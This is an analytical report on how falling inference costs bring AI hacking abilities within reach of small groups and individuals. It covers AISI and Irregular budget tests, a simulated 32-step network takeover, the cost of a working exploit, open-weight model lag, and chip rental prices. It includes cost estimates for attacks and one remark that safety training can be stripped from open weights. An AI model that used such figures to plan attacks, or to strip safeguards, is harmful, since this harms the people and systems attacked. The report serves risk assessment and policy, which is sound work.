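An agent that beats a person with a $1,000 budget will not necessarily achieve twice the gain if it is run twice. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly, leaving nothing for a second agent of the same kind. Similarly, later attempts at an open-ended problem add little once the agent has found every improvement it can. The formula for independent attempts leaves out this limit on heavy sampling.

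Newer models seem to have a higher limit. *TasteVal* (2026), published in October, compared agents with human experts on machine-learning research and counted both model fees and chip rental. On the four tasks for which it plots total spending, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost, and the experts weren't better value at any budget. This result can't be compared with the speedrun's to measure how much agents improved between July and October, because the tasks differ and almost two years of public effort had already used up the speedrun's easy gains.

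Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's speedrun agent runs, so even free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by only 10% to 30%. METR thinks its agents ran many more experiments than they needed, and a more careful setup could save much of the money spent on them. The remaining experiment cost would fall only as chips get cheaper to rent or as agents learn to reach the same result with fewer experiments.

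## Security tests that vary the budget

Breaking into computer systems is well suited to repeated attempts because an attacker can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked. If heavy sampling makes any dangerous ability affordable, hacking should be the first. The UK's AI Security Institute has run the same security tasks with very different token budgets, and other groups have published what it costs to find flaws in real software.

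### Success rates at larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed them 1,000 turns. Models released in November 2025 benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older models gained less.

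In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 18 points for each tenfold increase, close to the gain from repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

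Runs with the larger budgets were still cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on easy tasks, up to $20 on most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few.

Time horizons are another way to measure the gain. AISI measures them at 80% reliability, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert two hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives comparable figures from Lyptus Research. The last column of the table rescales each gain to a tenfold increase in tokens.

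| Tests | Budgets (tokens) | Time horizons | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, frontier models | 2.5 million, 50 million | 2 hours, 14 hours | 4.5× |
| AISI, one recent model | 2.5 million, 50 million | 40 minutes, 4 hours | 4× |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million, 10 million | 3.1 hours, 10.5 hours | 5.7× |

Within the range of these tests, a tenfold fall in token prices would let the same model handle tasks four to six times as long for the same money. New models would add to that gain. AISI found that the latest models' success rates on its short security tasks kept rising at budgets above 100 million tokens.

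AISI still caps some of its tests at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the best models solve nearly every task in the set, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't calculate a horizon. The capped figure is useful for ranking models, but it badly understates what an attacker could do. Even at the rate of AISI's most expensive runs, 2.5 million tokens cost only about $3.

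A low token limit also makes progress look slower. It cuts off the longest tasks first, which only newer models could have finished. AISI found that the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known long test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

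AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and its average progress was still improving at the limit. A later version finished in 6 of 10. No model has completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

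AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports the cost of a run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, covers a newer open-weight model.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete takeovers | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 11 | none | $85 |
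| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | none | $85 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | fewer than GLM-5.2 | none | $1.19 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 11 | none | $46 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 | – |

Seven months after Opus 4.5, GLM-5.2 got about as far for a little over half the price, a fall in cost of about 3× a year. The fall was faster on AISI's shorter tasks. On those that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, cost $15.17, a fall of about 15× a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 where Opus 4.5 had cost $12.50, a 45-fold drop in five months.

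These intervals are too short and the models too few for a reliable yearly rate, but the pattern matches Epoch AI's warning about small models and long tasks. DeepSeek's model was extremely cheap and did well on short tasks. But it fell behind on the network, where an agent has to follow a plan through dozens of steps, so an attacker who needs the whole sequence can't get it at DeepSeek's price.

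Mythos Preview cost several times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If a run cost five times as much, or $425, a complete takeover would cost roughly $1,400 at three successes in ten attempts and $700 at six in ten. The expert's 20 hours would cost $2,400 at $120 an hour. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so a takeover would cost about $460 if each run cost the same as one with GLM-5.2.

Real networks are harder to attack than AISI's test network, which has no defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms. Its builders also put in an attack route, and the agent starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker first has to get in. The results therefore apply best to small, poorly defended companies.

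In a separate test of exploits for a component of the Chrome browser, the most capable American models reached the most serious level in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 reached it in none. A lower price per run doesn't help an attacker who needs an exploit at that level and has only Kimi K3, unless many more attempts would eventually succeed.

### The cost of one success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that testers should publish the average cost of a success alongside the success rate. The measure is the same as cost-of-pass. Irregular gives the results of one leading model on two of its challenges:

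| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network attack | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The network challenge has a higher success rate than the cryptography challenge but costs four times as much to solve. A tester who saw only the cryptography challenge's 1.7% success rate might call it nearly impossible, although an individual could afford to run enough attempts to solve it. Irregular treats both challenges as practically solved.

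Most of the $965 went on runs that failed. Successful runs stopped when they reached the goal, at an average cost of $7.15, while failed runs continued up to a limit of 1,000 steps. If an attacker stopped every run at $15 and lost no successes, the cost per success would drop to about $350. AISI and Irregular found the same effect across their harder tasks, where the cost per success was high at small budgets, fell as the budget grew, and rose again once the extra money mostly prolonged runs that would fail anyway.

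The estimates may depend on very few successes. One success in 24 runs, or two in 48, would give a rate of 4.16%. If the sample was that small, a single lucky run could change the figure a great deal.

Irregular also says that money is the main barrier for criminals with limited means who attack many systems, can try again after a failure, and need only an occasional success. Cheaper runs are little help to a state that wants to enter one well-defended system unnoticed. One failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route, so the state needs a high chance of success within a few attempts. For tasks that no model has solved, Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before stopping, since a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that a model can't do the task than a failure after $2.

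### Scanning 2,849 contracts

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without human involvement, so a flaw in one can be valued by the amount a thief could take. In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws, working only in a simulator.

The sweep cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, and found two exploitable flaws, an average of $1,738 per flaw. The average simulated theft was $1,847, which left a profit of $109 per flaw. The figures are very uncertain because only two flaws were found. A 95% interval for the cost of finding a flaw runs from about $500 to $14,000.

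Because the sweep barely broke even, a lower cost would raise its profit sharply. If it became 13 times cheaper, it would cost about $270, and the total profit would rise from $218 to about $3,400. That assumes nobody else would find the flaws first, which is doubtful because other attackers and defenders would have the same cheaper tools. A real attacker independently found one of the two flaws four days after the agent did.

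Xiao and colleagues also measured how many tokens a successful exploit took across four generations of Claude models, which Anthropic released within six months. The median fell by 70.2% according to their text and by 65.8% according to a chart caption. Either way, the same number of tokens produced about three times as many successes, or 8 to 11 times as many over a year at that pace. They put the average fall at 22% per generation, which seems to be 65.8 divided by three. Successive percentage falls compound, so the correct rate is about 30%.

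At the same time, the share of contracts that AI agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56% in a year, counting only contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended. Newer models also gained less from repeated runs than models from a year earlier. Both findings fit the general pattern in which better models take the place of many repeated runs.

### What a software flaw costs to find

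DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched real software for flaws and repaired them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

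DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* describes the $152 as the cost of a successful submission, not the cost of finding a flaw. A successful submission could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report, or a bundle of these. The presentation also gives total spending of $359,000, enough for about 2,360 submissions at $152 each. Even with perfect results, the seven teams could have produced only about 1,400 different submissions from the planted flaws and the supplied reports. Duplicates probably make up much of the difference. *SoK*, a review of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that one system generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

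Dividing the $359,000 by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw, including patches. One team working alone would have paid less per flaw, because the seven teams often found the same ones. Even so, $5,000 is probably a better estimate than $152 of what a new flaw cost in 2025.

Language models accounted for $82,000 of the total, so free tokens would have reduced it by just 23%. The rest of the money went on ordinary computing, much of it for conventional testing tools that run a program on huge numbers of inputs.

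Zhang and colleagues later tried standard methods on the same planted flaws under ideal conditions. A conventional tool without AI found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general programming agent, produced valid patches for 33 flaws when given proof of each one. Its model fees were $119.53, or $3.62 per valid patch. A specialised agent cost $221.69 and patched 31. Checking the two agents' patches by hand took two person-weeks. At $120 an hour, that would cost $9,600, or 28 times the combined model fees.

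The cost of a successful run can be misleading, as Mythos Preview's search of the OpenBSD operating system shows. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by a commenter on the forum Hacker News, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so the average was probably around $500 per finding.

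Turning a known flaw into a working attack became much cheaper within a few months because the success rate rose. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview 250 trials each to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in two trials and Mythos Preview in 181. Even if a Mythos Preview trial cost five times as much as an Opus 4.6 trial, each success would cost about one-eighteenth as much. The trials left out some of Firefox's protections, so neither success rate applies to the browser that people use. Anthropic also turned a known flaw in the Linux operating system into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000 of inference.

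### Small models and isolated code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a startup with its own system for finding flaws, argues that much of this ability was already cheap. He cites a test of eight small or inexpensive models on flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. All eight, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

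The Hacker News commenter objected that the models had been shown where to look. Fort had cut out the relevant code and supplied background, while Mythos Preview had searched whole codebases. Fort acknowledges this and describes the test as narrow, but argues that a well-designed system can divide a codebase into small pieces and have a cheap model examine them all.

That could work only if the model doesn't report flaws in safe code. Fort gave six models the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. They recognised the flaw every time but also reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs, and only one model was right about both versions every time.

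Checking false alarms can cost far more than the search itself. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 pieces of 2,000 tokens each, one of them flawed. Reading it all with the $0.11 model costs $2.20. If the model raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the safe pieces and a person charges $10 to check each alarm, the checking costs about $67,000. Repaired code looks very similar to flawed code, so the rate for ordinary code should be lower. But even at a rate of 1%, checking the hundred false alarms would cost $1,000.

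*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) attributes part of Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms to its ability to build working attacks, which lets it check its own findings. Epoch AI considers the model a clear advance at building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but is less sure that it finds many more flaws on a fixed budget. On curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently found most of the program's other flaws.

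Fort is therefore probably right that recognising many flaws is cheap, but this doesn't extend to carrying out a full attack. None of the small models proposed the method that Mythos Preview used to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several suggested other methods, but Fort did not run them.

Attackers and defenders also have different amounts of checking to do. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to confirm each report, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found in the company's programme with about 50 partner organisations. The limit on security is now how fast people can verify, disclose and patch these flaws. Cheaper tokens would lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be handled.

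### Chips, laboratories and skill

Some attacks need a lot of ordinary computing, whose price falls far more slowly than the price of AI. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number from a public list of challenge numbers. Some older systems still use 1,024-bit keys, which organisations with very large computing resources could probably break, but individuals and most small groups could not.

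By the standard estimate, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much computing as factoring an 829-bit one. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, it will take about 13 years for the cost of factoring the larger number to fall to what the smaller one costs today. At 13× a year, the rate for AI, it would take about two years. Cheaper tokens won't shorten the 13-year wait, but better factoring software could, and AI may well write that software.

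AISI's budget experiments are only weak evidence about biological weapons, because the scarce resource in biology is laboratory work. The closest tests are HealthBench, where larger budgets barely helped, and Humanity's Last Exam, which includes biology questions. Neither measures the ability to make anything in a laboratory.

Testing a biological design requires materials, equipment and someone with the practical skill to use them, and it may take days or weeks. Suppose a design costs $1 in tokens, a laboratory test costs $500 and takes a week, and one design in 50 works. On average, a success then costs $50 in tokens and $25,000 in laboratory work, and takes almost a year if the tests run one at a time. A 13-fold fall in token prices would save about $46 of the $25,050 total.

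A better model could save far more. If one design in five worked, the laboratory bill would drop to $2,500 and the time to five weeks. So in biology, models with better biological knowledge could lower the barrier, even though cheap repeated attempts do not. A model can also give a beginner instructions for a procedure, but instructions are a poor substitute for practice, and the beginner's mistakes would add the cost of more failed tests.

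### More flaws on record, but no rise in incidents

Cheaper attacks should eventually appear in public records, and the number of known flaws has already jumped. Across 21 large organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. It later raised its 2025 figures, so the true increases are somewhat smaller. Epoch AI also cautions that people were looking harder for flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a large enough budget.

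AI's growing skill at hacking doesn't seem to have led to more attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5.

This is some evidence against the view that cheap AI quickly leads to a wave of attacks, but the period is less than a year, and victims often discover or report a break-in months later. The number of incidents can also stay flat while attacks become more serious. Safeguards may also have limited attacks, since Anthropic restricted access to the models that are best at hacking. The best open-weight model in AISI's July test completed the simulated takeover only once in ten attempts, so until recently, criminals without access to restricted models had few AI tools that could carry out a long attack without human help.

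## How soon small groups can afford a capability: models and records

A criminal who can't use a restricted model has to wait for a comparable unrestricted model that is cheap enough to run. Two works on AI policy lead to different expectations about that wait. One implies that almost every capability eventually reaches individuals, while the other argues that expensive inference makes publicly available models less useful, except to people who need only a few tasks done.

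### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how AI capabilities spread as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. They wrote about the cost of training a model, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of running one. If someone spends *i* dollars, the performance *p* they get is

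*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Training a program to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of almost four each year. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the biggest spenders.

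Suppose a leading company spends $100 million, a smaller company $1 million and an individual $10,000, and the cost of a given capability falls 10× a year. If a capability costs $100 million at first, the leading company can afford it immediately, the smaller company after two years and the individual after four. By then, the leading company's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so the individual is still four years behind. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including most of the dangerous ones.

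Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. During this period, defenders can use the better model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. This works best where a repair is possible. In biology, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model, so Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

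The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so later progress added little and smaller developers could catch up. The same could happen with attacks on poorly defended networks. Once a cheap model succeeds nearly every time, a better one adds little for the attacker. Defenders with large budgets would still have the advantage of being able to run many more copies of their models.

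### Stolen and open weights when inference is expensive

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would happen if training runs stopped growing and developers got new abilities mainly by using more inference on each task. Leaving out the later stages of training, the computing that a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

total computing ≈ *ND* + *dNI*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of answers the model gives and *I* the number of tokens per answer. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Inference then overtakes training after 10 billion answers. If each answer takes 100 times as many tokens, it does so after 100 million.

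Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) or downloads an open-weight model avoids the training cost, *ND*, but still has to pay for inference. Ord therefore argued that expensive inference would make weights less worth stealing, and open-weight models less useful and less dangerous.

Needing more inference per agent would also limit how many copies of a model could run at once. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at a time with frontier models. If each agent needed 100 times as much inference, the same chips could run only 300,000 to 1.7 million.

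The strength of this argument depends on *d*, the number of answers a user needs. Suppose a weak model needs $100 of inference to do a task. A company with a million tasks a day would pay $100 million a day, but a person with ten tasks would pay $1,000 in total.

Ord himself makes this exception when he discusses laws that apply only to models above a certain amount of training. By his rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training. With 10,000 times the usual inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷, although its training would be below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Ord expected that people might at first do this for a few important tasks.

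He also pointed out that many methods of using extra inference stopped helping beyond some point, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. AI companies were quickly raising that limit, and o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini.

One report in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, fits the exception well. In October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. They succeeded for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Thousands of exploits would be expensive at that price, but an individual could afford one and a small group could afford all six.

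The rest of Ord's argument is now less convincing, because training runs kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. A thief would therefore get much more for free than in Ord's scenario. Expensive inference also protects against large-scale misuse only until its price falls.

Even so, Ord mentions that a high initial price lets researchers study a system, or demonstrate it to political leaders, before it has large effects. A developer that spends $1 million on repeated attempts at a dangerous task can learn what people with less money may be able to do later, and prepare for it.

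### How long the wait lasts

If a capability costs *C* now and its cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, it costs *C* ÷ *f*^*T* after *T* years. Someone with a budget of *B* can afford it once that equals *B*, so the waiting time is

*T* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln *f*

The table applies this to a capability that initially costs $1 million. The highest rate is the average that Roodman and Bye found, and the lowest is close to the slowest estimate for a single mathematics test.

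| Budget | 13× a year | 5× a year | 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (small group) | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| $1,000 (individual) | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |

If the initial cost is actually $10 million, the small group's wait doubles, but the individual's grows by only a third. An error in the factor by which the cost falls each year can matter more, since the individual waits more than twice as long at 3× as at 13×.

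The constant rate is a simplification, because costs fall fastest when a capability is new. If *f*(*a*) is the annual factor at age *a*, the logarithms of the successive falls add up, and the wait ends when

∫₀ᵀ ln *f*(*a*) d*a* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*)

The next table uses Roodman and Bye's rates. The rate falls from 75× a year to 4.7× a year over the first two years, following a straight line on a log scale. In the last row, only chips improve after those two years, at 1.49× a year.

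| How the cost falls | $1 million to $100,000 | $1 million to $1,000 | $10 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13× a year throughout | 0.9 years | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 75× slowing to 4.7×, then steady | 0.6 years | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 75× slowing to 4.7×, then 1.49× | 0.6 years | 4.6 years | 10.4 years |

The cost falls fastest at first, and the small group needs only that early part of the fall, so its wait is shorter than at a constant 13×. An individual who wants a capability that started at $1 million waits about as long as at the constant rate, unless the fall slows further. For a capability that starts at $10 million, the wait depends mostly on how fast the cost falls after the second year, for which there is little data.

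Zhu's quality-adjusted index, the slowest market-wide estimate, implies a much longer wait. Its rate of 0.73 log points a year can replace ln *f* in the formula directly, so a thousandfold fall takes 9.5 years. For a buyer who never switches models, the rate is only 0.10, and even a tenfold fall takes 23 years.

The formula can also overestimate the wait. At 13× a year, the cost of matching the o3 preview's record on ARC-AGI-1 would have taken 4.8 years to fall as far as it did. It took 19 months, mainly because newer models needed far fewer attempts.

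Costs other than AI reduce the inference budget in the formula. An individual who must spend $900 of a $1,000 budget on materials has $100 left for inference, which adds 0.9 to 2.1 years to the wait. If the materials cost more than $1,000, cheaper inference never makes the task affordable.

### Models that run on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open-weight models small enough for one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched the frontier performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, also from July, scored one point higher than o1 on the Intelligence Index.

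This wait is far shorter than most of those in the tables because the starting cost was much lower. An ordinary answer from o1 cost cents or dollars, whereas the formula was applied to capabilities that cost $1 million. The card's owner also got only what o1 could do in ordinary use. Matching what a company could get from o1 with thousands of attempts would take longer.

However, heavy sampling on a card that someone already owns is slow but inexpensive. Suppose the card generates 100 tokens a second and uses 600 watts. A thousand attempts of 20,000 tokens each would take 2.3 days and use about $5 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner could run several such batches a month.

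In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that the finding matters for policy because it implies that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That conclusion is probably too strong. The comparison used general tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, and didn't cover long agent tasks, which seem to suit small models least. Epoch AI itself warned that the lag in real use may be longer.

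The figure is also getting old. In November 2026, the August 2025 study was still the latest on consumer hardware in Epoch AI's list. Small models have kept improving since then. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o after a delay of 23 months. His comparison uses HumanEval's short coding problems, so it is weak evidence about harder work.

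Meanwhile, the best open-weight models no longer fit on a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, as much memory as 44 RTX 5090 cards.

### How far open-weight models trail

People who can't run the largest open-weight models at home can rent chips or pay a hosting company. How long they wait for a capability depends on how far the best open-weight models of any size trail the closed ones.

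On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the four-month lag since January 2026 equals 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so 8 points would normally take almost seven months. Closed models have therefore probably improved unusually fast, and the gap in ability is larger than a four-month lag would normally mean.

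Other estimates depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same Intelligence Index score. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on private benchmarks, which are harder for developers to tune their models to. For hacking, AISI compared models on short tasks and simulated networks in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives an estimate from October.

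| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | capability index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | hacking, simulated networks | just under 7 months |
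| Epoch AI | hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag also changes abruptly when a new model comes out, so a single figure for it can be out of date within weeks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag's peak at almost ten months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap about a month later, when DeepSeek released R1.

These records fit the access effect, but the lag is shorter than falling training costs alone would allow. *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5× a year. Better methods make a given level of capability about 3× cheaper to train each year, and better chips make it another 1.49× cheaper, or roughly 4.5× in total. A developer with a constant budget would fall behind by a further ln 3.5 ÷ ln 4.5 years, or about ten months, every year. Open-weight developers have avoided this,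 presumably by raising their budgets and learning from the leaders' models and methods.

Users of open-weight models don't pay for training, so how soon they get a new capability depends on whether a few companies keep publishing weights. If those companies stopped, existing models would remain available, but new capabilities would reach individuals much later.

The performance effect is visible too. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

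The lag is the most time defenders have before a capability spreads without safeguards. If the lag is six months, and a developer takes two months to discover that its new model can exploit a type of flaw and another month to warn software makers, three months remain to repair the flaws and get users to install the repairs. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so defenders now seem to have less time. AISI cautions that the newer result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

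### The price of renting chips

The cost of running an open-weight model depends on the price of chips, which doesn't always fall. Cloud companies cut their prices in 2025 as supply caught up with demand. Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged about 44% less for Nvidia's H100 chips from that June.

GPU rental prices rose again in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents and attributed the shortage to demand for Anthropic's models, the growing use of open models, and new money raised by AI companies. In April, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had risen 48% in 60 days, to $4.08 an hour. It cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029.

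H100 rents were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs checked price lists in August and again on 10 October, and found that the hourly price had risen from $5.19 to $5.97 for capacity booked in advance at AWS, and from $3.29 to $3.99 at Runpod, a smaller company. Prices rose even though the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5× a year, so demand must have grown even faster.

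A single 40% rise in rents lengthens the wait by ln 1.4 ÷ ln *f*, which is only 1.6 months if the price is falling 13× a year and 3.7 months if it is falling 3× a year. A lasting shortage that raised rents 40% every year would cause a longer delay. It would slow a price fall of 5× a year to 3.6×, and the individual's wait for the $1 million capability would grow from 4.3 years to 5.4.

Renters can also save by choosing a cheaper service. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports on-demand rental prices of about $2 to $12 an hour, and finds that chips the owner can take back at any time sometimes cost less than $2. Such interruptions are a serious problem for a company serving customers, but they matter much less to someone making a thousand separate attempts at one task, who loses only the attempts in progress.

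Running the largest models is still expensive. Kimi K3 would need at least 18 H100s just to hold its parameters, and in practice probably three machines with eight chips each. At $3.99 per chip per hour, that costs about $96 an hour, so $1,000 pays for ten hours and $100,000 for about six weeks. A hosting company can share machines among many customers, which makes a short job much cheaper. Renting whole machines makes sense mainly for someone who has enough attempts to keep them busy or doesn't want a host to see the requests.

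### Buying access and running a model oneself

A provider's listed price applies only to the customers and requests it accepts. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, improve safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Anyone can then copy the model, and people with the weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

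Some arrangements fall between those extremes and give another company partial control. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check who their customers are, look for suspicious activity and shut down models that cause harm. They note that AWS stopped serving the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

| How the user runs the model | Who can stop the user |
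|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | the developer, which also processes every request |
| Open-weight model from a hosting company | the host, but the user can move to another |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | the cloud company, which may not see the requests |
| Open-weight model on the user's own chips | nobody, short of the police |

For harmful tasks that providers refuse, the wait therefore has two parts. The user first waits *L* years for an open-weight model that can do the task, then waits for its cost, *C*ₒ, to fall to the budget:

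*T* = *L* + ln(*C*ₒ ÷ *B*) ÷ ln *f*

If *C*ₒ is already below the budget, the wait is *L*. Suppose an open-weight model that can do the task for $5,000 comes out after six months. A small group with $100,000 can use it immediately. An individual with $1,000 has to wait for the cost to fall fivefold, which takes about another year at the 4.6× a year that *The Price of Progress* found for open-weight models on science questions. The small group's six-month wait comes entirely from the closed developer's restrictions and the open developers' lag.

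Current rules mostly address closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risks but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that limits on training are a useful first filter but also need rules on inference. It sorts controls on inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement. All three are much easier to apply to a company's data centre than to a gaming card in someone's home.

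Open weights help defenders too, including those who can't afford the best closed models or don't want to send private data to a provider. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this overstates the benefit, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

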